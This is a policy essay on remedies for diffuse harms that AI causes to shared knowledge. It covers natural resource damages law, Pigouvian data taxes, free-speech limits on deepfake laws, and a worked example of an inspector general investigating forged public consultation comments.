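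Two representatives are better than one when members of the affected public could reasonably want opposite results, because a single representative would have to choose between the groups before the overseer had heard from either. Suppose a regulator is considering whether chatbots should refuse all questions about elections. One representative could speak for voters whom wrong answers might mislead, and the other for voters who have trouble finding the information elsewhere, perhaps because they don't read the country's main language well. Two representatives would also be better for the town that has to choose between its newspaper and its chatbot, and for almost any proposal to restrict what people may say.

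## Remedies when there is nobody to compensate

A representative who proves her case still has to ask for a remedy. Courts usually order whoever caused a harm to compensate the injured person, but when the harm is diffuse, nobody has a distinct loss to repay. Dividing money among everyone affected achieves little. When Google settled a case about its users' search terms, about $5.3 million remained after fees for some 129 million people, or four cents each. The settlement instead gave the money to six organisations that worked on internet privacy.

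### Choosing a remedy

An overseer has six main remedies to choose from and will often need more than one.

| Remedy | When it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Order to stop | The conduct breaks a clear rule, and the harm is continuing or hard to reverse | It can take away something useful, and it repairs no earlier damage |
| Conditions on release | The developer can reduce the harm by changing the product | Conditions go out of date as the product changes |
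| Disclosure and data access | The evidence is still weak and the company holds the rest of it | Nothing changes unless somebody acts on the information |
| Penalty | The company broke a rule and gained from it | The money usually goes into a general budget |
| Restoration | Somebody can rebuild the shared good or provide an equivalent | Some losses are permanent |
| Payment into a fund | Many companies contributed, or repair will take years | Whoever controls the fund can favour friends |

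Suppose a chatbot keeps giving voters the wrong registration deadline. The overseer could order the company to correct the deadline within a day, or to direct voters to the official website, without restricting the chatbot's other uses. It could also require the company to pass an accuracy test before the next election and publish the results. If the company had already accepted that duty and ignored it, a penalty would make sense.

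A penalty doesn't have to equal the harm, which helps when nobody can put a price on it. It has to make breaking the rule unprofitable. If a company gains $G$ from a violation and the authority catches a fraction $q$ of violations, the fine $F$ must satisfy

$$F > \frac{G}{q}$$

If skipping the election tests saves a company €2 million, and the authority catches one violation in four, the fine must exceed €8 million to deter this. This approach works for a clear breach but is poorly suited to the decline in publicly posted programming answers, because the chatbot companies may have broken no rule and earned much of their gain by helping people.

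A fund can direct money to the public good that was harmed, but the company paying into it may also have a say in how it is run. In 2013 Chief Justice John Roberts expressed concern about a Facebook settlement that put about $6.5 million into a new privacy foundation with a Facebook manager on its board. A fund for public knowledge should keep the paying company off its board and publish its grants.

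### How natural resource damages work

American law on natural resource damages combines several of these remedies. When a company spills oil or a hazardous substance, federal and state officials can act as trustees for the damaged river, forest or wildlife and recover money from the company without identifying an injured person. Under the Superfund law of 1980, they must spend the money on restoring the resource, replacing it or acquiring an equivalent.

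The trustee first checks whether a spill may have damaged natural resources, and then plans an assessment. Next it establishes that there was an injury, measures its extent and puts a price on it. Finally it writes a report and demands payment. An injury is a measurable adverse change in the resource, but Swegle explains that pollution above a regulatory limit counts as an injury in itself. A limit on how often an AI system gives wrong answers about voting could work in the same way.

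The settlement over the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill came to $8.1 billion, the largest of its kind when Bradshaw (2015) wrote about it.

In 1986 the Interior Department issued a rule that set damages at either the cost of restoring the resource or the value of the use that people had lost, whichever was lower. Ten states and three environmental groups objected, and the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., struck the rule down in *State of Ohio v. United States Department of the Interior* (1989). The court gave the example of a spill that killed a colony of fur seals. Each seal's market value would be about $15, the price of its pelt, which would not cover the cost of restoring the colony.

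The department's logic was that of a driver who declines to spend $8,000 repairing a car worth $5,000. The judges found that Congress had rejected this logic for natural resources. It had told trustees to spend all the money on restoration, so it could hardly have wanted them to recover too little to finish the job. Restoration cost is therefore the basic measure, except where restoration is impossible or its cost is grossly disproportionate to the value of the lost use. Trustees can also recover the value that people lose while the resource recovers, and the cost of the assessment. Total damages are then

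$$D = R + L + A$$

where $R$ is the cost of restoration, $L$ the interim loss and $A$ the cost of assessment.

### Pricing the Exxon Valdez spill

The interim loss is the hardest part to measure because it includes losses to people who would never have visited the place, which economists call lost passive use.

In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez hit a reef in Alaska's Prince William Sound and spilled 11 million gallons of oil. Searchers found 22,600 dead birds, and scientists estimated that the oil had killed between 75,000 and 150,000. The economist Jerry Hausman and two colleagues later valued the lost recreation at only about $4 million. To measure the loss to Americans in general, the State of Alaska paid for a contingent valuation survey, which asks people what they would pay for something that nobody sells.

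*Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use* (Carson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2003) describes a survey about the Exxon Valdez oil spill. Interviewers visited a random sample of American households and spent about 40 minutes with each respondent. They explained the spill with maps and photographs but left out pictures of oiled birds, which might have inflated the answers. They then described a plan under which two Coast Guard ships would escort every tanker through Prince William Sound for ten years and prevent a second such spill. Respondents were asked whether they would vote for the plan if it cost their household a stated amount in a one-time tax. At $10, 67% said they would, and at $120, 34% did.

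A follow-up question offered each person a higher or lower amount. From all the answers, Carson and colleagues estimated that the median household would pay $30.30. Multiplying this by the number of English-speaking households gives

$$\$30.30 \times 90{,}838{,}000 \approx \$2.75 \text{ billion}$$

The original study reported $2.8 billion, based on the median. The median is roughly the tax that a bare majority would vote for, but it understates what all households together would pay, because some would pay far more than $30. The lowest average consistent with the answers was $53.60, for a total of $4.87 billion. A curve fitted to the same answers gave an average of $79.20 and a total of $7.19 billion, about 2.6 times the original figure.

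Exxon settled with Alaska and the federal government for $1 billion, or about $11 for each of these households. That is 36% of the study's lowest total. Exxon also spent over $2 billion on spill response and restoration, but the emergency response does not count as compensation. The amount to compare with the study's total is therefore between $1 billion and about $3 billion.

Exxon and the American Petroleum Institute commissioned much of the criticism of surveys that ask people what they would pay to protect nature. The critics argued that people spend imaginary money too freely and may be paying for the pleasant feeling of supporting a good cause. In the best-known experiment, William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups what they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from oil. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. If people would pay about the same to save a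 hundred times as many birds, a court can't use their answers to measure the damage from a spill. The economists Peter Diamond and Jerry Hausman concluded that having no number was better than using one from such a survey.

Carson and colleagues reply that a careful survey does better. Their respondents would pay more if they expected a second spill to do more damage, and less if they doubted the escort ships would work. Only three of 1,043 accepted a payment above 2% of their income, and a repeat of the survey two years later produced almost identical estimates. A government panel led by the Nobel laureates Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow concluded that these surveys can provide useful information if they follow strict guidelines. An article in the magazine Choices (1993) adds that being hard to measure is a poor reason to leave passive use out.

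The reply is only partly convincing. People who expect worse damage may care more about nature, so this pattern is weaker evidence than an experiment that assigns different amounts of damage at random. But answers that stay the same for two years are unlikely to be guesses.

A similar survey about shared knowledge would be harder still, because nobody can say how much chatbots have damaged public debate as confidently as Alaska's interviewers could say how many birds had died. Respondents would be pricing whatever description the interviewer gave them. Supporters of the winning party might also value a distorted election differently from supporters of the losing one. A survey could still help an overseer choose between concrete proposals, such as a public archive or a local reporter.

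### What money can restore

Restoration cost is easier to estimate for shared knowledge, provided that the trustee starts from the function of the damaged good. If programmers meet 100,000 new kinds of problem a year, raising the share with a public answer from 50% back to 80% would take 30,000 more answers a year. At $50 each, they would cost $1.5 million. The lost use could be worth far more. If five million programmers each lost an hour a month, the loss could be worth $1.8 billion a year. In the fur seal case, by contrast, restoration cost more than the lost use. A company could reasonably object to a bill for $1.8 billion as speculative, but it would find it harder to avoid paying a share of $1.5 million on those grounds.

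The town that lost its newspaper to a free chatbot would not need to revive the whole paper, which cost €1 million a year. If residents need only independent reporting on the council, one reporter and a free website might cost €80,000. Meetings that nobody covered in the meantime could be reported on later only if the council had recorded them.

If machine-written comments have buried the real ones in a public consultation, the authority can reopen it, and a court may be able to cancel the resulting decision. It is harder to persuade people to take part again once they have concluded that nobody reads their comments.

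Other losses are permanent. Paid writers can replace the answers that volunteers used to post, but not the volunteers' habit of correcting one another without pay. A voter who missed a deadline cannot vote in that election, and a rerun would be a different election. The trustee can at most provide an equivalent, such as a reliable voter guide for the next election. It should not spend the money on a campaign to restore trust in the institution, because the institution may not deserve that trust.

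### Taxes and permits instead of lawsuits

A trustee can recover money only after the damage, and only by winning or settling a case. In *Data Pollution*, Ben-Shahar (2018) argues that society should control this kind of damage in advance, as it does with factory smoke. His main example is the use of Facebook's data to target voters with false political advertisements around the 2016 American election. He points out that the larger harm was to the election, and so to people who had never used Facebook, although lawyers treated it mainly as an invasion of Facebook users' privacy.

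Like Smuha, he thinks private lawsuits and users' consent cannot control harms that are hard to trace and fall mostly on other people. He adds that courts have no good way to price such harms.

Ben-Shahar is just as sceptical of laws that make companies disclose their practices to consumers. People ignore the notices, and have even less reason to read them when the harm falls on others. But this objection hardly applies when the information is meant for overseers. He accepts that a public register of toxic releases may help authorities respond to them. Similarly, a chatbot's error rates would be useful mainly to regulators, researchers and journalists.

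The remaining option is public regulation, such as permits and limits on data collection. These would reduce the harm, but they would also block unforeseen benefits, such as detecting epidemics from internet searches. Officials who issue permits also tend to be too cautious, because a harm they allowed is more visible than a benefit they prevented. Letting companies trade data permits, as they do sulphur dioxide permits, would defeat the purpose, because the danger comes from one company combining many kinds of data.

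A Pigouvian tax, which equals the harm an activity does to others, would let each company decide whether the activity was still worthwhile. Ben-Shahar suggests charging it when a company collects data, for example when a shopper buys from Walmart's website rather than with cash in a shop. Making companies pay users for their data would not work, because companies and users produce the harm together and the payment would only divide the proceeds between them.

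The rate is hard to set. Scientists can estimate the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide, but Ben-Shahar himself asks, "What is the cost figure attached to distorted Presidential elections?" It is also unclear what a tax on AI should apply to. A tax on personal data would not address the decline in public programming answers, which has little to do with personal data. A tax on every chatbot answer would charge as much for a recipe as for an answer that somebody would once have posted in public.

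*Defining the goal of a data tax* distinguishes a tax meant to reduce harm from one that brings the value of data into the ordinary tax system. The second kind looks better suited to shared knowledge. A legislature could tax large AI companies as it taxes other profitable businesses and spend the revenue on local reporting and public archives, without having to prove that chatbots caused the decline. But this tax would give companies no reason to do less damage. Ben-Shahar's case against relying on private lawsuits is therefore more persuasive than his case for pricing the harm.

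### The danger of letting the state decide what is true

Any remedy for damage to shared knowledge requires somebody to decide what counts as damage, and a government with that power could use it against its critics. This risk is serious enough to rule out some remedies.

In the United States, the First Amendment protects even deliberate lies unless they fall into a recognised category such as fraud or defamation. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against falsely claiming to have won a military medal. A law that restricts speech because of its content must usually pass strict scrutiny, which requires it to serve a compelling interest by the least restrictive means.

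Thirty-one states have passed laws on election deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or sound (Gardner and Cleland, 2026, *Protect Elections by Punishing Deception Narrowly, Not by Banning Technology*). California's law let anyone who received a materially deceptive recording about a candidate or an election sue the person who posted it. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), federal district judge John Mendez accepted that deepfakes can mislead voters and that California had a compelling interest in preventing this. But he struck the law down because it punished fakes that hurt a candidate or undermined confidence in an election, but not fakes that helped a candidate or increased confidence. It also let almost anyone become a "censorship czar", since an "almost boundless" group of people could sue without proof of harm.

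The ruling is awkward for advocates of diffuse interests because letting people sue without a personal injury solves the problem of standing, but also helped to defeat this law. Open standing is much safer for complaints that a company withheld data or skipped a required test than for complaints about what somebody said.

Mendez suggested narrower laws, such as one limited to demonstrably false statements about when, where or how to vote. Such a law would cover a false registration deadline, but even it may be vulnerable in court. In August 2026 a federal appeals court exempted the Minnesota Voters Alliance, a conservative group, from Minnesota's law on election misinformation before the November midterms, according to Raw Story's *Right-wing group exempted from voting lie ban by court* (2026).

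Courts can block labelling rules as well as bans. Montana required disclaimers on negative political advertisements with AI-generated content (MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026)). In September 2026 a federal judge barred officials from enforcing the law against one political committee and its coordinator (Lutey's *Federal court blocks Montana’s AI campaign ad law* (2026)). But California's separate requirement that campaigns disclose AI in their advertisements remained in force after Mendez first blocked the state's deepfake law (Los Angeles Times' *Judge blocks California law that targeted deepfake campaign ads* (2024)).

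Platforms are also protected by Section 230, a federal statute that shields them from liability for what users post. Mendez relied on it to strike down a California law that would have made platforms remove deepfakes of candidates that users reported close to an election (Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025)). California has appealed, according to HLLI's *Kohls v. Bonta*, an account by lawyers for one of the plaintiffs. How far free speech protects a chatbot's own answers is less settled. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a case about a teenager's suicide, was not yet prepared to treat a chatbot's output as speech.

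Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights gives governments more room to restrict expression. A restriction must have a basis in law, serve a listed aim such as protecting the rights of others, and be necessary in a democratic society. Governments still cannot punish every falsehood. In *Salov v. Ukraine* (2005), the European Court of Human Rights found that Ukraine violated Article 10 by convicting a man for passing on a false newspaper report that the president had died. In *Google LLC and Others v. Russia* (2025), it found that Russia violated Article 10 by fining Google for not removing political videos from YouTube.

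In *NIT v. Moldova* (2022), the European Court of Human Rights upheld a regulator's decision to withdraw the licence of a television station whose news favoured an opposition party. The rule requiring balanced news served a legitimate aim in that case, but a government could use the same rule to silence its opponents.

### Rules that avoid judging content

Many proposals try to avoid these problems by regulating the scale of communication, impersonation, provenance (where something came from) or the concentration of ownership. American courts generally apply a more lenient test, called intermediate scrutiny, to rules whose purpose is unrelated to what people say.

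A limit on how many messages one sender may post treats every opinion alike. But in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the US Supreme Court struck down limits on campaign spending because they reduced the amount of political speech. The European Court of Human Rights, by contrast, upheld a ban on paid political advertising on television and radio in *Animal Defenders International v. United Kingdom* (2013), by nine votes to eight. Even a neutral limit can favour people who are already famous over those who need many messages to be heard.

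Impersonation is often easier to regulate. Two days before New Hampshire's 2024 primary, thousands of voters received calls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting. The FCC fined the consultant responsible $6 million for faking the caller's number, so it did not have to decide whether anything in the message was true. Parody is harder to regulate because a judge has to consider what a video says to decide whether it deceives people or makes fun of a politician. Christopher Kohls, for example, challenged California's law after making a mock campaign advertisement with an imitation of Kamala Harris's voice.

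Rules on provenance require people to reveal something about how they made their work. A text watermark, for instance, slightly biases an AI model's choice of words so that software can recognise the pattern. Mike Masnick, whose article appears in Techdirt's *deepfakes* collection, argues that the EU's requirements will mainly burden people who use AI properly. Gardner and Cleland point out that a liar can evade a law that defines a particular technology by switching to another tool. In their example, Los Angeles County's registrar reported that someone had used AI to alter public footage of ballot counting to support claims of fraud. As an alternative to such rules, the county could publish its original footage with a digital signature, which would let anyone check a copy without restricting anyone.

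Limits on concentration restrict who can own the means of communication. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or leave the American market. The Court relied on the risk to the data of 170 million users, not on the government's other argument that China might manipulate what they saw. Power over ownership can still give a government influence over content. The FCC approved the sale of CBS's parent company in July 2025 after the buyer promised to appoint an ombudsman to review complaints of bias.

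The distinction between rules that target content and rules that target something else is therefore useful but unreliable. It helps to ask what an official must decide to apply the rule. Checking who placed a call or who owns a company requires no view about politics. Checking a statement about a registration deadline means judging whether it is true, but the official can look up the deadline, and so can anyone who doubts the official. Letting an official decide whether an article "undermined trust" gives the official far too much freedom, whatever the rule's stated target.

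Even restoration can fail this test, because somebody has to choose who receives the money. In the town that lost its newspaper, the council should not choose the reporter who will cover its meetings. Residents could instead receive vouchers for any news outlet, but most might choose one that doesn't cover the council.

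## A worked case: machine-written comments in a public consultation

Officials who consult the public want to know what people think and why. If many comments carry the names of people who never wrote them, they mislead the officials and anyone else who reads the record. Each person whose name was used has an individual complaint, but the damage to the consultation is a diffuse harm to collective self-government.

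### Fake comments from 2017 to 2026

The largest known case happened before chatbots. In 2017 the FCC consulted on repealing its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites or charging companies for faster access. The New York attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments were fake, as Arbel (2021) reported. Major internet providers had paid over $4 million to "lead generators", firms that collect contact details for marketing, and these firms produced 8.5 million fake comments in favour of repeal. According to Today's General Counsel's *AG Report* (2021), investigators found no evidence that the providers knew of the fraud directly, and fake comments came from both sides. Another 7.7 million apparently came from one 19-year-old student, according to Government Technology's *How many 2017 public comments on net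 neutrality were fake?*

Fake responses, if counted, would have reversed the apparent result of a 2023 British consultation on smoking and vaping. The health department received 118,756 responses and excluded 90,835 of them as the work of bots. The UK government's *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024) explains that these responses did not follow the path a person would take through the form, and that many arrived rapidly from a few internet addresses. If they had been included, 81.3% of respondents would have opposed restrictions on disposable vapes, but 79.6% of the remaining respondents were in favour, and the government went ahead with a ban.

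Nason Maani and Anna Gilmore, who published these percentages in October 2026, could not check the department's classification because the department withheld the technical data. Nobody has established who sent the fake responses. Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026) points out that the study does not blame AI, although newspapers did. The fake responses contained only multiple-choice answers, so a simple script could have produced them.

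The best-known American case since then is still unresolved. In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution around Los Angeles, voted 7–5 against rules to discourage gas heaters. The board had received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, while most items on its agenda attract a handful of comments. One email thanked the district's executive officer for opposing a rule that his agency had written. A public affairs consultant had hired CiviClick, which advertised itself as an AI-powered advocacy platform, to run the campaign.

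Staff contacted 172 of the named senders. Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* reports that only five replied, and that three of them knew nothing about the emails. Even if those five had been a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the share of fake emails would run from about 15% to 95%, so the district was right to draw no conclusion. CiviClick denies using AI in this campaign. It is also unclear whether the emails changed the vote, because almost 40 local governments opposed the rules and a federal prosecutor had threatened to challenge them in court, according to *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, Government Technology's reprint of the Los Angeles Times investigation.

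Comment totals can mislead even when nobody forges a comment. Until September 2026, anyone who attached a file on the US government's Regulations.gov website could say how many people it represented, up to 999,999, and the site added that number to the published total. Marcum and Haddad tested this and pushed one total from 310 to over a million (*GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, 2026). Journalists had reported 500,000 comments on a federal grants proposal that had received about 164,000.

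AI also helps real people take part. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026) in California noted that it can help them draft comments and prepare testimony, and may be especially valuable to people with disabilities. The state's new law, SB 1159, tries to protect this use. It prohibits knowingly using AI to "falsely represent" that a person contacted a government agency, but people may use AI for their own comments, provided they do not send many more than an ordinary person would. The legislature passed it without any votes against, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026), and the governor signed it on 30 September 2026. Two civil liberties groups had opposed an earlier version, arguing that it made participation harder without doing much about fraud.

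### A consultation with forged comments

Suppose that in 2027 a regional transport agency in California proposes to charge drivers $5 to enter a city centre. The agency receives 20,000 comments. One advocacy firm submits 15,000 of them, all against the charge, and the other 5,000 are in favour. Several residents then find comments under their names that they did not write. The board will vote in three months. The agency has an inspector general, an independent official who can obtain documents, publish findings and require the agency to respond to them.

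She begins with a statement of interest, and sets the threshold before anyone has checked a comment:

> The shared good is a consultation record that shows what residents think about the charge, and why. All residents of the region, including those who never comment, jointly hold an interest in this record. It serves collective self-government, because the board can respond to residents' views only if it knows them. A setback occurs if more than 5% of the comments carry the names of people who neither wrote nor approved them. It is not a setback if most comments oppose the charge, if somebody organised them, or if people used AI to write them.

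The best alternative would be to protect the people whose names the firm misused. They have a clear grievance and would make good witnesses. But the firm could settle with them all and leave the false record in front of the board.

For evidence, her staff draw 500 comments at random, then telephone or visit the named authors. They reach 400, and 240 of these (60%) say they neither wrote nor approved the comment. The margin of error at 95% confidence is

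$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{400}} \approx 0.048$$

or about 5 percentage points. Applied to all 20,000 comments, that is 12,000 forgeries, give or take about 1,000. The 100 people whom nobody reached might differ from the rest. If every one of them had written their comment, the share of forgeries in the sample would be 48%, and allowing for sampling error could lower it to about 44%. This is still far above the threshold.

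The true balance of opinion is less certain. All 240 forgeries came through the firm. Of the 160 people who confirmed their comments, 60 were against the charge and 100 in favour, which reverses the apparent majority. But of the 100 comments from people who were not reached, 75 were against the charge. If all 100 were genuine, opponents would be ahead by 135 to 125. The inspector general can therefore report that the record contains thousands of forgeries, but cannot report that most commenters want the charge.

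She could instead have run an AI detector over all 20,000 comments, which would have cost much less than visiting people at home. But a detector estimates whether a machine wrote the text and cannot show whether the named person approved it, which is the question in the statement of interest.

Oversight of the case begins with a complaint to the inspector general before the board votes. The developer of the language model that wrote the comments has no obvious duty to report them under California's law on catastrophic risk. Taking the firm to court under SB 1159 is a more serious alternative, because a ruling would deter other firms. But somebody would have to prove that the firm used AI and knew the comments were false, and CiviClick's denial shows how hard it may be to prove even the use of AI. The section that creates the ban, which GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026) reproduces, sets no penalty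 and does not say who may enforce it. The board would probably vote long before a court ruled.

Any resident may complain, without showing that their name was used. Hearing only from people named on forged comments would produce fewer complaints and better first-hand evidence, but most of those people don't know their names were used. After the South Coast vote, somebody built a website, *Was an AI-generated public comment filed in your name?*, where people could search for their own names, but few would think to look.

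Open complaints have their own drawback, since people can write those with AI too. In November 2026 a senior Labour Party caseworker said that AI had helped to produce half of the emails her team received, according to *The Guardian* (2026), Kommersant's summary of that newspaper's report on British institutions. The inspector general therefore combines complaints that make the same allegation. She opens an investigation based on the evidence in them, regardless of how many there are.

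The transport agency has the duty to protect the record. It invited the comments, designed the form and controls what it publishes, so its position is much like a trustee's, whether or not a court would apply the public trust doctrine. It must collect enough contact details to check a sample of the comments. In 2024, an Irish government department heard that a vaping firm had offered people financial incentives to respond to a consultation. The Irish Times (2024) reports that the department could not identify any response as fraudulent because it had not collected identifying information.

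Placing the duty on the advocacy firm instead would be fairer in one way, since the firm did the damage. But that would protect the record only once somebody had identified the firm, and nobody has yet identified the sender of the British vaping responses. Making the agency responsible also has a drawback, because the checks that stop forgeries will deter some people who worry about what officials will do with their details. Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* quotes a specialist in public engagement who recommends light checks, such as asking for a postcode. A postcode alone would not let the agency find a sample of authors, so it should also ask for a telephone number or address and keep it out of the published record.

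The inspector general chooses a local voters' association as the representative because it has taken no position on the charge and publishes its donors. An environmental group noticed the forgeries first and knows more about the campaign, but it wants the charge and would gain if the board ignored the opponents. It can serve as a witness instead. The best alternative is the state attorney general, who has much stronger powers to obtain the firm's records but is an elected politician with many other cases. Campaigners asked California's attorney general to investigate the South Coast emails, but no formal investigation had begun when Takemura wrote about them. One representative is enough, because residents who disagree about the charge can't reasonably disagree about whether it is wrong to forge their neighbours' names.

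The voters' association asks for a remedy in four parts:

1. The agency postpones the vote and writes to all 15,000 people named on the firm's comments.
2. It removes every comment that the named person disowns, and marks the others as confirmed or unconfirmed.
3. It reopens the consultation for 30 days, and seeks the cost from the firm.
4. When the board decides, it answers the arguments in the comments and doesn't cite the totals.

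Deleting all 15,000 comments would be quicker, and the British health department did something similar. That was reasonable if, as the department said, the responses it excluded were unambiguously from bots. Here, one in five of the people reached had written or approved the comments the firm submitted in their names, so deletion would remove the comments of about 3,000 genuine opponents. Treating a failure to reply as proof of forgery would be nearly as bad. If those 3,000 people answered the agency's letter at the same rate as in South Coast, where 5 of 172 replied, only about 90 of their comments would stay in the record. The association's remedy is slower and leaves many unconfirmed forgeries on file, so the board must not rely on the count.

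### The same comments, with consent

In a variant that changes only one fact, all 20,000 comments come from real people who read and approved drafts that AI wrote for them. The firm still submits 15,000 of them, and the board still votes in three months. Supporters of the charge complain to the inspector general that a machine wrote the opposing comments.

The case fails at the statement of interest because nobody's name appears on a comment they did not approve, and the statement does not count organised campaigns or AI drafts as setbacks. The inspector general would have to describe a different harm to continue. Christopher Cabaldon, the state senator who wrote SB 1159, suggests one. He told Planning Magazine that commenting has always taken some effort, and that if AI reduces the effort to zero, officials can no longer tell what really matters to people.

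This is a real loss of information, but it is a poor basis for a complaint. Effort was never a fair measure of how much people care, because writing a letter is much easier for a retired lawyer than for someone who works nights or struggles to write in English. American federal law also gives the measure little weight. *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (Marcum and Paine, 2026), written by two former federal officials who handled public comments, notes that the law does not require agencies to consider how many comments arrive and puts more weight on the arguments in them.

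If none of the 400 people reached in this run denies their comment, the share of forgeries is probably below 0.75%, or about 150 comments. The 0.75% comes from solving $(1-p)^{400} = 0.05$ for $p$, the highest share that would still leave a 5% chance of finding no forgeries. A detector might still flag nearly every comment. An overseer who had chosen the detector would then reach the same finding in both runs, and in this one would treat about 20,000 real people as fakes.

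A resident can still complain, and the inspector general can still read the complaint, but she will find no breach. SB 1159 does not help the complainants either, since each person sent one comment and nobody misrepresented who was taking part. A single association can no longer speak for all residents, because some of them wrote with AI and others fear that their own comments will be lost among the AI drafts. If the agency proposed to limit AI drafts, each group would need a representative. The remedies from the first run are no longer justified, because removing or marking the comments would penalise people for accepting help.

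Only the agency's duty remains, in a different form, because the agency now has to find the arguments in 20,000 comments and answer them. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes using AI to group comments by the issues they raise, so that an agency can show how it dealt with each issue. This would also keep a resident's unusual point from being missed in one badly written paragraph, provided that staff check what the software leaves out. If the board wants to know how many residents support the charge, it should commission a survey. A random sample of 1,000 would estimate support to within about 3 percentage points. The 20,000 comments can't provide such an estimate, even if they are all honest, because they come only from people who chose to comment.

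Real cases will often fall between the two runs. A person may tick a box on a campaign website and never see the letter that follows, or approve a draft that wrongly states that the charge is $50. The first person has arguably not approved the comment, so the overseer should decide before sampling whether a ticked box counts as approval. The second has approved it, but on false information. That is a different setback, and the overseer could find evidence of it in the drafts without telephoning the people who signed them.

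### A checklist for judging a mechanism

The questions below apply to any process that claims to protect a shared interest from AI, whether a regulator, a company or a court runs it. A sign of failure is a reason to investigate, not proof that the process is broken. For example, if both sides of a dispute were equally likely to bring each case, the first three would all come from the same side a quarter of the time, but the first eight would do so less than 1% of the time. Even eight in a row from one side might only mean that the other side was responsible for most of the harm.

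| Question | Sign of failure |
|---|---|
| Does a written statement name the shared good, the people who hold it and what does not count as a setback? | Officials describe criticism of themselves as a harm to public trust |
| Did the overseer fix the test and the threshold before seeing any results? | The threshold moves after a result that somebody dislikes |
| Does the process accept samples and statistics as evidence? | It asks every complainant for a named victim |
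| Can the overseer obtain records and test systems without the company's consent? | Every finding relies on what the company chose to supply |
| Can people complain if they have never used the product? | The process has never admitted such a complaint |
| Must the overseer answer by a fixed date and give reasons? | Nobody outside has ever seen the reasons for a refusal |
| Does someone have a duty to act when nobody complains? | Investigations begin only after newspaper reports |
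| Can representatives with opposing views use the process? | One side has brought every case |
| Do people know who pays the representative, and can someone replace her? | She has never published an account of her work, and nobody has the power to ask for one |
| Does the remedy repair the shared good without excluding people who took part honestly? | Fines go into a general budget, or fewer real people take part afterwards |
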